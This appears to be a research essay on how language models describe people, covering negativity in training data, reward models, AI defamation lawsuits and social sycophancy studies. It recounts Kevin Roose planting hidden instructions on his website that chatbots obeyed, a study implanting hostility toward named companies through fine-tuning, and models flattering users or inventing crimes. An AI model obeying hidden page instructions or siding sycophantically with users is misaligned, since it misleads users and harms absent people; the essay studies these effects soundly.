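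Publishers have a commercial reason to prefer bad news. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 randomised trials in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Readers clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so each extra negative word added roughly one click per 2,800 displays. Even on this site, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones.

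A base model learns from text, so clicks affect it only if they change what publishers write or what others copy. Copying could matter a lot, since only 33% of online news articles are original, according to an estimate cited in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024). Developers remove duplicates before training, but reworded stories are harder to catch. The surgeon's sanction could therefore appear in the training text many times in slightly different words, even if her twenty-two years of ordinary operations never appear.

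### The similarity of good facts

There is also an argument, based on the density hypothesis in psychology, that training text should make models too kind. The hypothesis is that good things resemble each other more than bad things do. *Is good more alike than bad?*, a study of how people evaluate fictitious politicians, cites experiments that mapped the similarity between words and found positive words closer together than negative ones.

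Scholten and colleagues apply the idea to language models, using a wealthy person as their example. The good facts might be donations to a home town, an appearance at a celebrity gala and support for the arts, while the bad ones might be harsh factory conditions, dubious opinions about democracy and tax evasion. Texts about the good facts use similar words in similar contexts, so learning one of these facts also makes the others a little more probable. The bad facts have less in common, so they reinforce each other less. When a model writes about this person, the good material could therefore displace the bad.

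Whether the description comes out flattering depends on how the model turns its associations into a paragraph. Suppose the training text contains 60 articles about a wealthy person, with 30 praising their generosity and 10 each criticizing their factories, politics and taxes. Praise and criticism are equally common, but generosity is the most common single topic. A model that always opened with the most common topic would always open with generosity. If it chose its opening topic in proportion to the articles, it would open with something bad half the time. If it gave each topic one sentence, it would write one good sentence and three bad ones. So the similarity among the good facts could make them dominate the description, but it could also make the bad facts look more numerous. Scholten and colleagues predict the flattering outcome but don't test it.

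They also predict that a model's answers will depend on how much text it has read about each subject. If the training text contains twice as much about one political party as about another, both good and bad, a question about advantages should favour the better-documented party, and a question about disadvantages should count against it. Similarly, a hospital administrator who asked which of two surgeons had more failings might get the name of the more famous one, even if their records were equally good.

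### What a name carries

Models learn what the public thinks of particular people. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, asked 600 people to rate well-known figures on likability and five personality traits, and kept the 226 figures whom at least ten raters recognised. They then fitted a regression to predict the ratings from GPT-3's representation of each name, a list of 12,288 numbers that encodes its meaning. To test this, they predicted each person's ratings with a regression fitted only to other people's data.

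The predicted and actual personality ratings correlated at between 0.78 (extraversion) and 0.88 (openness), after a correction for noise in the human ratings. The correlations were still 0.53 to 0.70 when Cao and Kosinski controlled for likability, age and gender, which suggests that the predictions reflected more than a general sense of who is likable. For comparison, an individual human rater's scores correlated with the group average at only 0.56 to 0.66. The regression also ranked "alcoholic" third of 525 adjectives for low conscientiousness, although the questionnaire did not mention drinking.

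This is strong evidence that GPT-3 had stored people's reputations, but it can't show whether the model made them worse. The predictions came from a regression fitted to human ratings, which will reproduce the average human rating even if the model leaned positive or negative. The close match between the average predicted likability (29.1 on a 200-point scale) and the average human rating (29.0) is therefore little evidence that GPT-3 was unbiased.

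Preference tuning doesn't erase this knowledge. In a follow-up, *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 how far most people would agree with statements about the same 226 figures. Its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. Here too, a correlation doesn't reveal any general lean, since a model that rated everybody one point less agreeable would have the same correlation. The question was also about public opinion, so the answers don't show how much a reputation affects ChatGPT-4's own description of someone.

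### The case of Kevin Roose

When public opinion about someone changes, the reputation stored in a model like GPT-3 stays out of date until developers train a new model. A chatbot that searches the web can change its answer much sooner. The journalist Kevin Roose may have encountered associations from both training and web search, which are easy to confuse.

Roose's article about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, appeared in The New York Times on 16 February 2023, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*. For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, he says someone asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" The model replied with a rant of several paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." Meta released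 Llama 3 more than a year after the Sydney conversation, and the model had no connection with Microsoft.

Roose hypothesizes that AI systems learned from the coverage to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat". The association is plausible, given how much GPT-3 encoded about famous names, but the sense of threat is much more speculative. Bjarnason, a web developer, mocks the idea and suggests that Roose found it easier to believe that chatbots resented him than that people on the internet disliked him. If many people had written angrily about Roose, a model could repeat their anger without any loyalty to Sydney. The question to Llama 3 also asked about feelings, which may have led the model to play a resentful character. Screenshots that readers chose to send can't separate these explanations. It would help to ask the same model the same question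 about other critics of AI, and a neutral question about Roose.

Roose then tried to improve his reputation, and described the results in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). He added invisible white text and coded instructions to his website, telling AI models to describe him favourably. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, chatbots began to praise him within days and left out the earlier negative coverage unless asked about it. He also planted a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated it, but labelled it humorous.

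The moon story shows that ChatGPT had obtained the text of Roose's page. Developers rarely retrain a model within days, so the chatbots probably found the new text by searching, though Roose could not rule out a coincidence. If the earlier hostility came from training, his edits would have left it in place and only added kinder text for the chatbots to find. Asking the same models about him with search switched off, before and after the edits, would have tested this.

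### How a reward could soften or sharpen a description

Preference tuning begins with a model that already has such associations. After raters have compared pairs of answers, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. The gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

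Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the idealised version of this method, the odds of the model writing A instead of B change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β allows more drift.

Suppose that before tuning, the model is equally likely to mention the surgeon's sanction in a vague clause or to explain it in full, and raters prefer the vague version 60% of the time. The score gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of the vague version become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the tuned model writes it 98% of the time.

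Raters could easily have such a preference. They may have no time to look up the medical board's decision, and guidelines about avoiding harm make a damaging claim about a living person look risky. A pleasant, cautious paragraph is a safe choice. (Raters may also reward agreement with the user, which could push a description in either direction.)

Rewarding balance could have the opposite effect. If raters have learned to distrust one-sided praise, they may prefer descriptions that include some criticism. The criticism of the surgeon is real and serious, but a colleague of hers with a clean record would also need a "controversies" paragraph, and the model would have to fill it with a minor complaint or a hospital dispute that barely involved him. By the same arithmetic as before, a 60% preference for such paragraphs could put one in almost every description.

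Together, the two rewards might push a model to describe everyone in the same mildly mixed way, which would be too positive for a fraudster and too negative for someone blameless.

### What reward models prefer

Some evidence about the first of these mechanisms comes from reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a single word or word fragment, and each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

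The smallest model gave high scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and very low scores to slurs, "Hitler" and "murderers". It also scored "pathologist" at −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Some words may lower a description's score regardless of what it says about the person. But the network was trained on whole answers, so a single word is an unusual test, and "pathologist" is a strange answer to the question.

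Scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so the reward models distinguished "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "dreadful". When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only in five of the ten models. So these models don't simply score positive words higher, and a tuned model might use harsher words when asked for the surgeon's worst failing. Christian and colleagues suspect that the usual practice of asking raters which answer is better, never which is worse, makes reward models more sensitive to positive words.

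The reward models were also poor at ranking bad things. Users of the website EloEverything had compared 7,530 people, things and concepts in 1.8 million pairs. The models agreed only moderately with the resulting ranking (average rank correlation 0.29). Agreement was weaker among the 100 lowest items (0.08) than among the 100 highest (0.19), and most models ranked the Holocaust, which users had put last, substantially higher. If reward models are equally poor at judging how serious someone's wrongdoing was, tuning could teach a language model to criticise people more vaguely than it praises them. This is an extrapolation, because the question was again about greatness and the study didn't test descriptions of people.

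The best evidence that caution is rewarded comes from noncommittal answers. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to questions about both the best and the worst thing ever. In a search for longer answers that the smallest model scored highly, those that stressed how subjective the question was also did well, especially for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues think this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate.

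They also note that the best answers to the "worst" question scored lower than the best answers to the "greatest" one. In that search, an answer containing "regret" reached 4.6, while one containing "LIFE" reached 9.4. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only score differences between answers to the same question affect training. Adding ten points to every answer to the "worst" question would not change the result of the preference formula.

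The reward models' rankings often differed. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first among the EloEverything items, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". One developer's tuning might therefore soften descriptions while another's does not.

Many of the models also scored common words higher, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were. The researchers suggest that the base model's biases may carry over into the reward model that developers build from it. A bias in the training text could then affect a chatbot twice, through the base model and through the reward model.

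### Base models compared with tuned ones

A lean already present in base models can't come entirely from preference tuning. Rozado found a milder left–right gap in base models, but this is of limited use here because it concerns favouritism and may partly reflect noise. Marks and Vollberg provide a clearer comparison, though their study concerns money. When models rated each sum separately, the base model Llama 3.1 405B rated gains as more intense than equal losses, as did eight of the nine tuned models. The base model's fitted strength of feeling was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses, on a scale that ends at 50. For example, its fitted curve put winning £5 at about +41 and losing £5 at about −32.

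Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary, and it rests on a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, from an earlier set of tests. The lean appeared in 62% of its 60 simulated participants. The only tuned model that did not fit the pattern was also a Llama 3.1, the smaller 70B version, which rated small losses more intensely than small gains. Tuning may have weakened the lean in that family, or the difference may come from size. A tuned version of the 405B model would have been a better comparison.

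Two tuned models also rated all the sums in one list, and in those ratings the lean vanished or slightly reversed. It also largely disappeared when models chose between a gamble and a sure sum. A description of the surgeon presents her good and bad facts together, so it resembles the list more than the separate ratings. Nobody has shown that models treat good deeds like money won, but even if they do, the effect on a full description might be small.

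### Implanting a hostile view

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, tested a causal claim by changing what models learned about particular companies. They fine-tuned three small models that accept both images and text. For each of five companies or brands (Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok and Volkswagen), they mixed 100 question-and-answer pairs with consistently negative answers with 100 balanced pairs on unrelated subjects.

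Between 2% and 11% of the answers about the companies were negative before this training, and between 48% and 91% were negative afterwards. When asked about a picture of a Boeing factory, one model described the company as a major aerospace and defence corporation before the training, but afterwards it described "a troubling record of prioritizing cost-cutting over passenger safety". Liao and colleagues also asked each model about the four companies it had not been trained to criticise, and its answers hardly changed. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of answers about the target were negative after harmless fine-tuning and 72.3% were negative after hostile fine-tuning, so the content of the examples caused most of the shift.

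A small amount of one-sided text can therefore make a model hostile to one named subject while barely changing its other views. An audit that averaged results over thousands of names would miss this effect. The finding makes the first half of Roose's hypothesis somewhat more plausible, but half of the fine-tuning examples attacked a single company, whereas articles about Roose would have been a tiny part of Llama 3's training text. The method also trained the models to imitate given answers, so the finding doesn't show how tuning on raters' preferences would affect them.

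### The missing experiments

None of the other studies here changed a model's training and then measured how it described someone. Robertson and colleagues ran a causal analysis, but it examined readers' clicks, not models. It remains untested whether training on negative news makes models harsher about people, whether the similarity of good facts to one another makes them kinder, and whether preference tuning has either effect.

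Researchers could test all three with an open base model. They could write articles about invented surgeons, with good and bad facts of equal weight, and train separate copies of the model on different versions. They would train the first copy on more bad articles than good ones. The second would get equal numbers of each, but its good facts would be similar to each other and its bad facts would vary. The third would also get equal numbers, with varied good facts and similar bad ones. If Scholten and colleagues are right, the second copy should describe its surgeons more favorably than the third.

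To test preference tuning, researchers would tune copies of the same base model, each on the choices of a different group of raters. All the raters would compare the same pairs of descriptions. One group would choose the more pleasant description, another the more balanced one, and a third, with access to the full file, the more accurate one. The researchers should then test the tuned copies on surgeons with clean records and on surgeons with serious offences, and report the results separately. If rewarding balance leads a model to invent controversies about surgeons with clean records and excuse serious offences, an average over both groups of surgeons would hide it.

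## False accusations against real people

The best-known complaints about how language models describe people concern invented crimes. In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau, who had reported on criminal trials for years, asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. Each description fitted a defendant in a case he had covered. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

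The accusations were false, and Microsoft later gave Copilot a fixed reply to that effect. These cases may be better evidence of how models mix people up than of how they weigh good and bad facts, although turning an ordinary career into a criminal record looks at first like extreme negativity bias.

### How a bystander becomes the culprit

In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne suggests that Bernklau's name appeared so often near words about abuse, violence and fraud that a model learned to predict them as the most likely words to follow it. This is an untested inference. Copilot also searches the web, so it could have made the mistake while processing Bernklau's articles. German newspapers often withhold defendants' full names, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page.

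Neither version requires a preference for bad news. A model might describe a reporter who had covered the Olympics for twenty years as a gold medallist. A researcher could test this by asking a model about equally well-known court reporters and sports reporters, then counting how many court reporters it wrongly says were convicted of a crime and how many sports reporters it wrongly says won a medal. If the rates were similar, confusion would explain Bernklau's case.

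The same kind of confusion can affect a witness. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction was later expunged, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes a federal judge's summary of Keene's allegations. He alleges that when people searched Google in May and June 2025 for his net worth or whether he was still alive, the AI Overviews above the search results described him as serving life without parole. Allegedly, one gave his crime as the murder of three women, and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina.

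Hall, not Keene, received a life sentence without parole, and he has served part of it in Butner. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false statements, but any account of Keene's life has to mention Hall's crimes and punishment. A model could easily have produced the false statements by applying sentences about Hall to Keene.

A model can also confuse two people who have nearly the same name. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's briefing for clients, describes a suit by Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator. Microsoft's Bing had combined him with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The summary introduced the educator, but its next sentence described the other man and began "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". In October 2024 the court sent the dispute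 to arbitration, so there may never be a public ruling.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case is harder to explain because the accusation doesn't seem to be based on a real crime. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. A complaint filed for him by the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) describes him as a private citizen who has never been accused of a crime. Some details in the answer were correct, including his home town of Trondheim, the number of his sons, and the approximate age gap between two of them.

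Those details suggest that ChatGPT had some information about him, but there are other possible explanations. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that ChatGPT had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb accepts that the earlier searches may have influenced the answer. Producing several stories also made it more likely that one would match his family by chance. It would help to know what the other stories said, because if ChatGPT had also called him a novelist or a champion skier, it would look as though it was carelessly inventing both flattering and damaging claims.

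A model that knows nothing about a private person may invent the kind of story most often written about private people, which could well be about a crime. Suppose one private person in 1,000 commits a serious crime, and newspapers profile half of those who do but only one in 2,000 other people. In a population of a million, that gives 500 profiles of criminals and about 500 of other people. A model that learned from these profiles and wrote one for every person would describe about half the population as criminals.

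Unlike the other mechanisms, this one would bias the model against private people in general. It still differs from giving a bad fact too much weight, because there is no bad fact. The model's mistake is to write as if the person had been in the news, when it should say it has no information about them.

### What the courts have decided

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed their reputation. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means not ill will but that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

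When a model has invented a crime, the parties seldom dispute that the accusation is false, but fault is much harder to prove. Actual malice depends on what the speaker believed, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers find it implausible that a program predicting words "knew" anything in that sense. The claimant therefore has to prove what the responsible people at the company knew.

The radio host Mark Walters lost on nearly every element. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation, which was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. (Nieman Lab's article reported in 2024 that Walters had "successfully sued", eight months before he lost.)

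The court held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, the law professor Eric Goldman explains in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, which quotes the order at length. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and found out within about 90 minutes that the claim was wrong. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done, and conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. His lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. But the judge held that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make a mistake, the ABA Journal reports.

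Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much. But he expects lawsuits of this kind to disappear if a warning that the chatbot can err is enough to defeat a claim.

Two later rulings went against Google, but at a much earlier stage. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case before any evidence is in, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they could support a valid claim. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused such a request on 24 July. The claimant, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, lists 22 statements by Google's AI, including accusations of sexual assault, criminal convictions and a part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says they are all fabrications, and Google does not contend that they are true. Adams has not found that Google defamed him. In Delaware, a claim survives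 this stage if success is merely possible, a rule that the law professors Volokh and Bambauer call unusually permissive in *Can AI Libel You?*

This low standard matters for Starbuck's most striking allegation, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. His source is the AI itself, which allegedly admitted to an engineered bias against people whom Google's executives dislike politically and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe a chatbot that he describes as routinely untruthful. Adams replied that she couldn't rule out, before any evidence, that the system understood its own design and reported it accurately. She may have applied Delaware's rule correctly, but her ruling gives us almost no reason to believe the admission, since chatbots can make up confessions as easily as criminal records, especially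 if the user's questions suggest one.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) attributes the false claims to Bard, Google's first chatbot, but all 22 listed statements date from August to October 2025, well after Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Four of them repeat the claim about the Capitol riot. Starbuck had sued Meta over the same falsehood about six months before he sued Google. Perhaps both companies' models linked him to the riot because of his politics. Or perhaps news of the first lawsuit put his name next to the riot often enough for Google's model to connect them, in which case the lawsuit would have helped to spread the error. Most of the other accusations look more like improvised stories, with details such as a fictitious ex-wife, a conviction from 2001 and a shooting with a 9mm handgun.

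On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let most of Keene's case go forward too. He did not accept that a link to the correct Wikipedia page cures a false summary. He reasoned that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants a fact, and that a citation makes the summary look already sourced. Riehl's situation was very different, because he had chosen to use a chatbot he distrusted. Google also pointed to its disclaimer, but both judges postponed that question because neither had evidence of what users had seen.

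AI companies might also defend themselves with Section 230, an American statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Volokh and Bambauer think it doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates, while Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled.

### Why every lawsuit is about a damaging error

Nobody sues over a false compliment, so the fact that every lawsuit concerns a damaging error is no evidence of how many of the models' errors are damaging. Suppose that models make 1,000 false statements about people, half of them flattering and half damaging, and that 1% of the damaging ones lead to a lawsuit. There will be five lawsuits, all over damaging statements. If only 100 of the 1,000 statements were damaging but 5% of those led to a lawsuit, the result would be the same.

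We also can't infer a negativity bias from the number of lawsuits unless we know how many errors there were and how often people sue. The number is certainly small. In an undated entry in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh identifies two suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. Most people a model defames probably never find out, and many who do can't afford a lawyer.

The Battle case shows this selection within a single error. When Bing merged the two men, it gave the educator a conviction for levying war against the United States and the convict a career in aerospace education. Only the educator had a reason to complain, because the error made the convict look better. News outlets filter errors in a similar way. The BBC probably would not have covered Holmen's story if ChatGPT had falsely credited him with rescuing two boys from a pond.

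The wording of a question can also invite a negative answer. In a German case against Google, two Munich publishing companies complained that an AI Overview had tied them to fraudulent schemes. According to the security association ASIS International, the connections it described did not exist. Users got that answer by searching for a company's name with the word "scam". Adams's opinion doesn't give the prompts behind the 22 statements about Starbuck, so it is hard to tell how many came from a neutral question. Holmen's and Keene's cases are better evidence on this point because "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and "Jimmy Keene net worth" don't invite an accusation.

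To learn whether errors lean negative, researchers would have to sample people rather than collect complaints. They could pick names at random, some famous and some not, ask a model the same neutral question about each, and check every claim in the answers. They would then sort the false claims into flattering, damaging and neutral, and have people rate how serious each one was, since falsely accusing someone of murder matters more than falsely crediting them with a prize. Neither Renze's check of her chatbot-written memoir nor the browser study sorted errors this way.

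If 60% of the errors that are either damaging or favorable to a person are damaging, researchers need about 200 such errors to have an 80% chance of telling that split from an even one. For a split of 55 to 45, they need nearly 800. False claims also come in clusters, because a model that has invented a murder goes on to invent a trial and a sentence. It would be safer to count each person once, by the overall direction of the errors about them. If one description in ten contained a serious error, finding 200 people with errors would require a sample of about 2,000 people.

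Even if a clear majority of the errors were damaging, the cause would still be uncertain. The researchers could compare people whose names often appear near crimes, such as court reporters, with people whose names don't, such as accountants. If the damaging errors were concentrated in the first group, that would suggest confusion about who did what. If they were equally common in both groups, a general negativity bias would be more plausible.

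### Where the law stops

European data-protection law covers a wider range of errors than defamation law because it applies even when an error doesn't damage anyone's reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is inaccurate. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, Holmen's complaint was noyb's second against OpenAI. The first was about a wrong date of birth.

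noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. These are requests by one side, not findings by the regulator. OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT, and that the newer one searches the web and is more accurate. noyb's own complaint accepts that this may make a repetition less likely.

False claims are harder to correct in a model than in a file. Bernklau first filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person had written the accusations. After a Bavarian data-protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, then came back a few days later. Developers can block answers about a person, but according to OpenAI, such a block affects all information about that person, true or false. For a surgeon who depends on her reputation, a chatbot that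 gives no answers about her could be nearly as bad as one that repeats an error.

None of this helps someone much if their profile is accurate but slanted. Suppose a model describes the surgeon in four true sentences, which report her sanction, the patient's complaint that led to it, the board's criticism of her, and a newspaper's account of the hearing. The model leaves out her results, the surgeons she trained and the thirteen years since. A defamation claim would normally fail because no statement is false, and there would be no inaccurate item to correct under the GDPR's accuracy rule.

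American law has a partial exception called defamation by implication, under which true statements can be defamatory if together they suggest a false fact. A classic example is the 1978 Tennessee case *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, which Adams cites on a question of damages. A newspaper reported that a woman had found her husband at another woman's home and shot the other woman. It left out that the other woman's husband and some neighbours had also been there. The report implied an affair, and the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the literal truth of each statement was no defence.

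The doctrine would help the surgeon if the omission implied something specific and untrue. For example, "She altered a patient's notes. The patient died a week later" implies that the two events were connected. If they weren't, she might have a case. But the four-sentence profile implies only that the sanction is the most important thing about her, and a court can't easily call that judgment about emphasis false.

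Some GDPR provisions might cover more than accuracy. The regulation requires companies to process personal data fairly, and it gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, depending on what the company uses the data for. A lawyer could argue that a profile that mentions only the sanction is incomplete. That would be a harder argument than Holmen's, which relies only on accuracy, because somebody would have to decide how much of a person's life a short answer should include.

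This limit may affect Keene's own case. He amended his complaint on 14 October 2026 to add statements that allegedly appeared in Google's summaries this year. Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows court filings, reports in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) that these include a description of him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and a claim that he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene says that he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. Google had not yet responded when the site published its report. If Google corrected the errors, so that its summary included only Keene's 1997 guilty plea to a drug conspiracy and his ten-year prison sentence, the summary would be true but would still leave out the expunged conviction and his work against Hall. Keene would then have a much weaker case.

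## Private people described by only one side

Most of the people users describe to a chatbot have never been in the news. They are partners, relatives, colleagues and bosses, and the model has only the user's account of them. They are absent subjects, real people who cannot answer in the conversation. A model can describe them harshly even if it doesn't give bad facts too much weight, because the user chose the facts. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, also makes the model more likely to accept the user's reading of those facts.

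### What the user leaves out

Suppose a man did six considerate and six inconsiderate things last month. After a quarrel, his wife tells a chatbot about five of the inconsiderate ones and one of the considerate ones. If each considerate act counts as +2 and each inconsiderate act as −2, his month averages 0 but her account averages about −1.3. A model that weighed every fact she gave it correctly would still describe him too negatively.

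A one-sided account can be misleading even when the person giving it is honest. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on helping couples reflect on their conflicts, points out that each partner knows their own experience directly but has to infer the other's from incomplete evidence.

A careful reader would allow for the fact that angry people also complain about decent partners. Suppose 90% of people with a cruel partner would write a complaint like hers, as would 45% of people angry with a decent one. The complaint only doubles the odds that the husband is cruel. If one partner in ten is cruel, the probability rises from 10% to about 18%, so he is still probably decent.

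Adding the husband's account to the prompt would help show whether the model was harsh because of missing facts or sycophancy. If missing facts were the only cause, the model should judge him more fairly, and its judgment should no longer depend on which spouse is the user. If it still sides with the user, the problem is sycophancy.

### How readily models agree

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of agreement social sycophancy, meaning that a model protects the image users want to have of themselves, even when they need correction. They put 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and compared the answers with human ones. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of answers (22% for humans), avoided clear guidance in 84% (21%) and accepted the user's framing of the situation in 88% (60%).

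A user's framing matters most for people who are absent from the conversation, because it often includes a judgment of them. In a separate set of 3,777 statements from a Reddit advice forum, one user wrote, "I feel like I have a psycho girlfriend lol." A Qwen model responded that the user might be experiencing "some concerning behaviors from your girlfriend", although the user had not mentioned anything she did. GPT-5 responded with a suggestion to look at specific behaviour instead of labels and a question about what had happened.

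GPT-5 usually didn't answer that well. It left the user's assumptions unchallenged in about 95% of these statements, more than any other model and above the average of 86%. This part of the study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

Training may encourage validation, since Cheng and colleagues found slightly more of it in the answers raters preferred than in those they rejected.

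Rates in ordinary use may be lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 37,657 conversations, of which 12% concerned relationships. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier assessed traits such as frankness and willingness to push back, but not whether Claude was fair to the partner. A model can push back on a user's plans while accepting everything the user says about someone else.

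### Both sides of the same dispute

An answer that favours the user might be right, so *ELEPHANT* also tested models on both sides of a conflict. It used 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The forum had cleared the writer of every post used, and GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view. The models then had to judge the writer of each version either at fault or not at fault, without giving an explanation.

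On average, the models cleared both writers in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the small model Llama 3 8B. Rewriting the posts in the third person, so that no user appeared to be involved, hardly lowered the rate. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, and a larger Llama model's rate stayed about the same.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs. They compared the websites that the public uses with the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. The problem persisted in the newer models, and results from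 one access route can be a poor guide to results from the other.

A model can sometimes clear both people without contradicting itself. In one of Klem and Peters's examples, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The two questions are about different acts. A teenager can be reasonably annoyed with a parent who did nothing terrible, and in that case a consistent model would clear both.

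The rewriting also described the sports bar as a well-earned evening out, so the model judged different evidence. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited the flipped posts and found that 52% had lost important details. When Wang used only the faithful ones, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, cleared both sides less often than DeepSeek V3 (49% against 66%).

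The score also counts only pairs in which the model clears both writers. A model that blamed every writer would get a perfect score of zero, even though blaming both is as inconsistent as clearing both. The low rates for Claude and Gemini could reflect either consistent judgment or a tendency to blame writers. Publishing the share of pairs in which a model blamed both writers would help show which.

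*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that the choice of narrator matters. The researchers edited 2,939 posts from the same forum. When they changed the point of view but kept the content, 24.3% of the models' verdicts reversed, compared with 7.5% for superficial changes of wording. But the models were not simply agreeing with the speaker, because they often blamed narrators more when the narrators added a justification of their conduct.

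### One quarrel, told twice

Suppose the surgeon and her brother share the care of their father. She tells a chatbot that her brother promised to take their father to a hospital appointment on Thursday but never turned up and didn't answer his phone, so she had to cancel an operation. Her brother tells the same chatbot that he warned her on Monday that he might have to work, and that she never replied. He also says she called him useless in front of his children on Thursday evening.

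After a brother and sister quarrel, a sycophantic chatbot might tell her that her brother is unreliable and tell him that his sister is contemptuous. Both could be true, but each is a judgment of someone's whole character based on one bad day, as described by the person they quarrelled with.

Because the siblings have given the chatbot different facts, it can give them different verdicts and still be consistent, as long as it applies the same standards to both. For example, someone who can't keep a promise should make sure the other person knows, someone who receives a warning should answer it, and nobody should humiliate a parent in front of their children.

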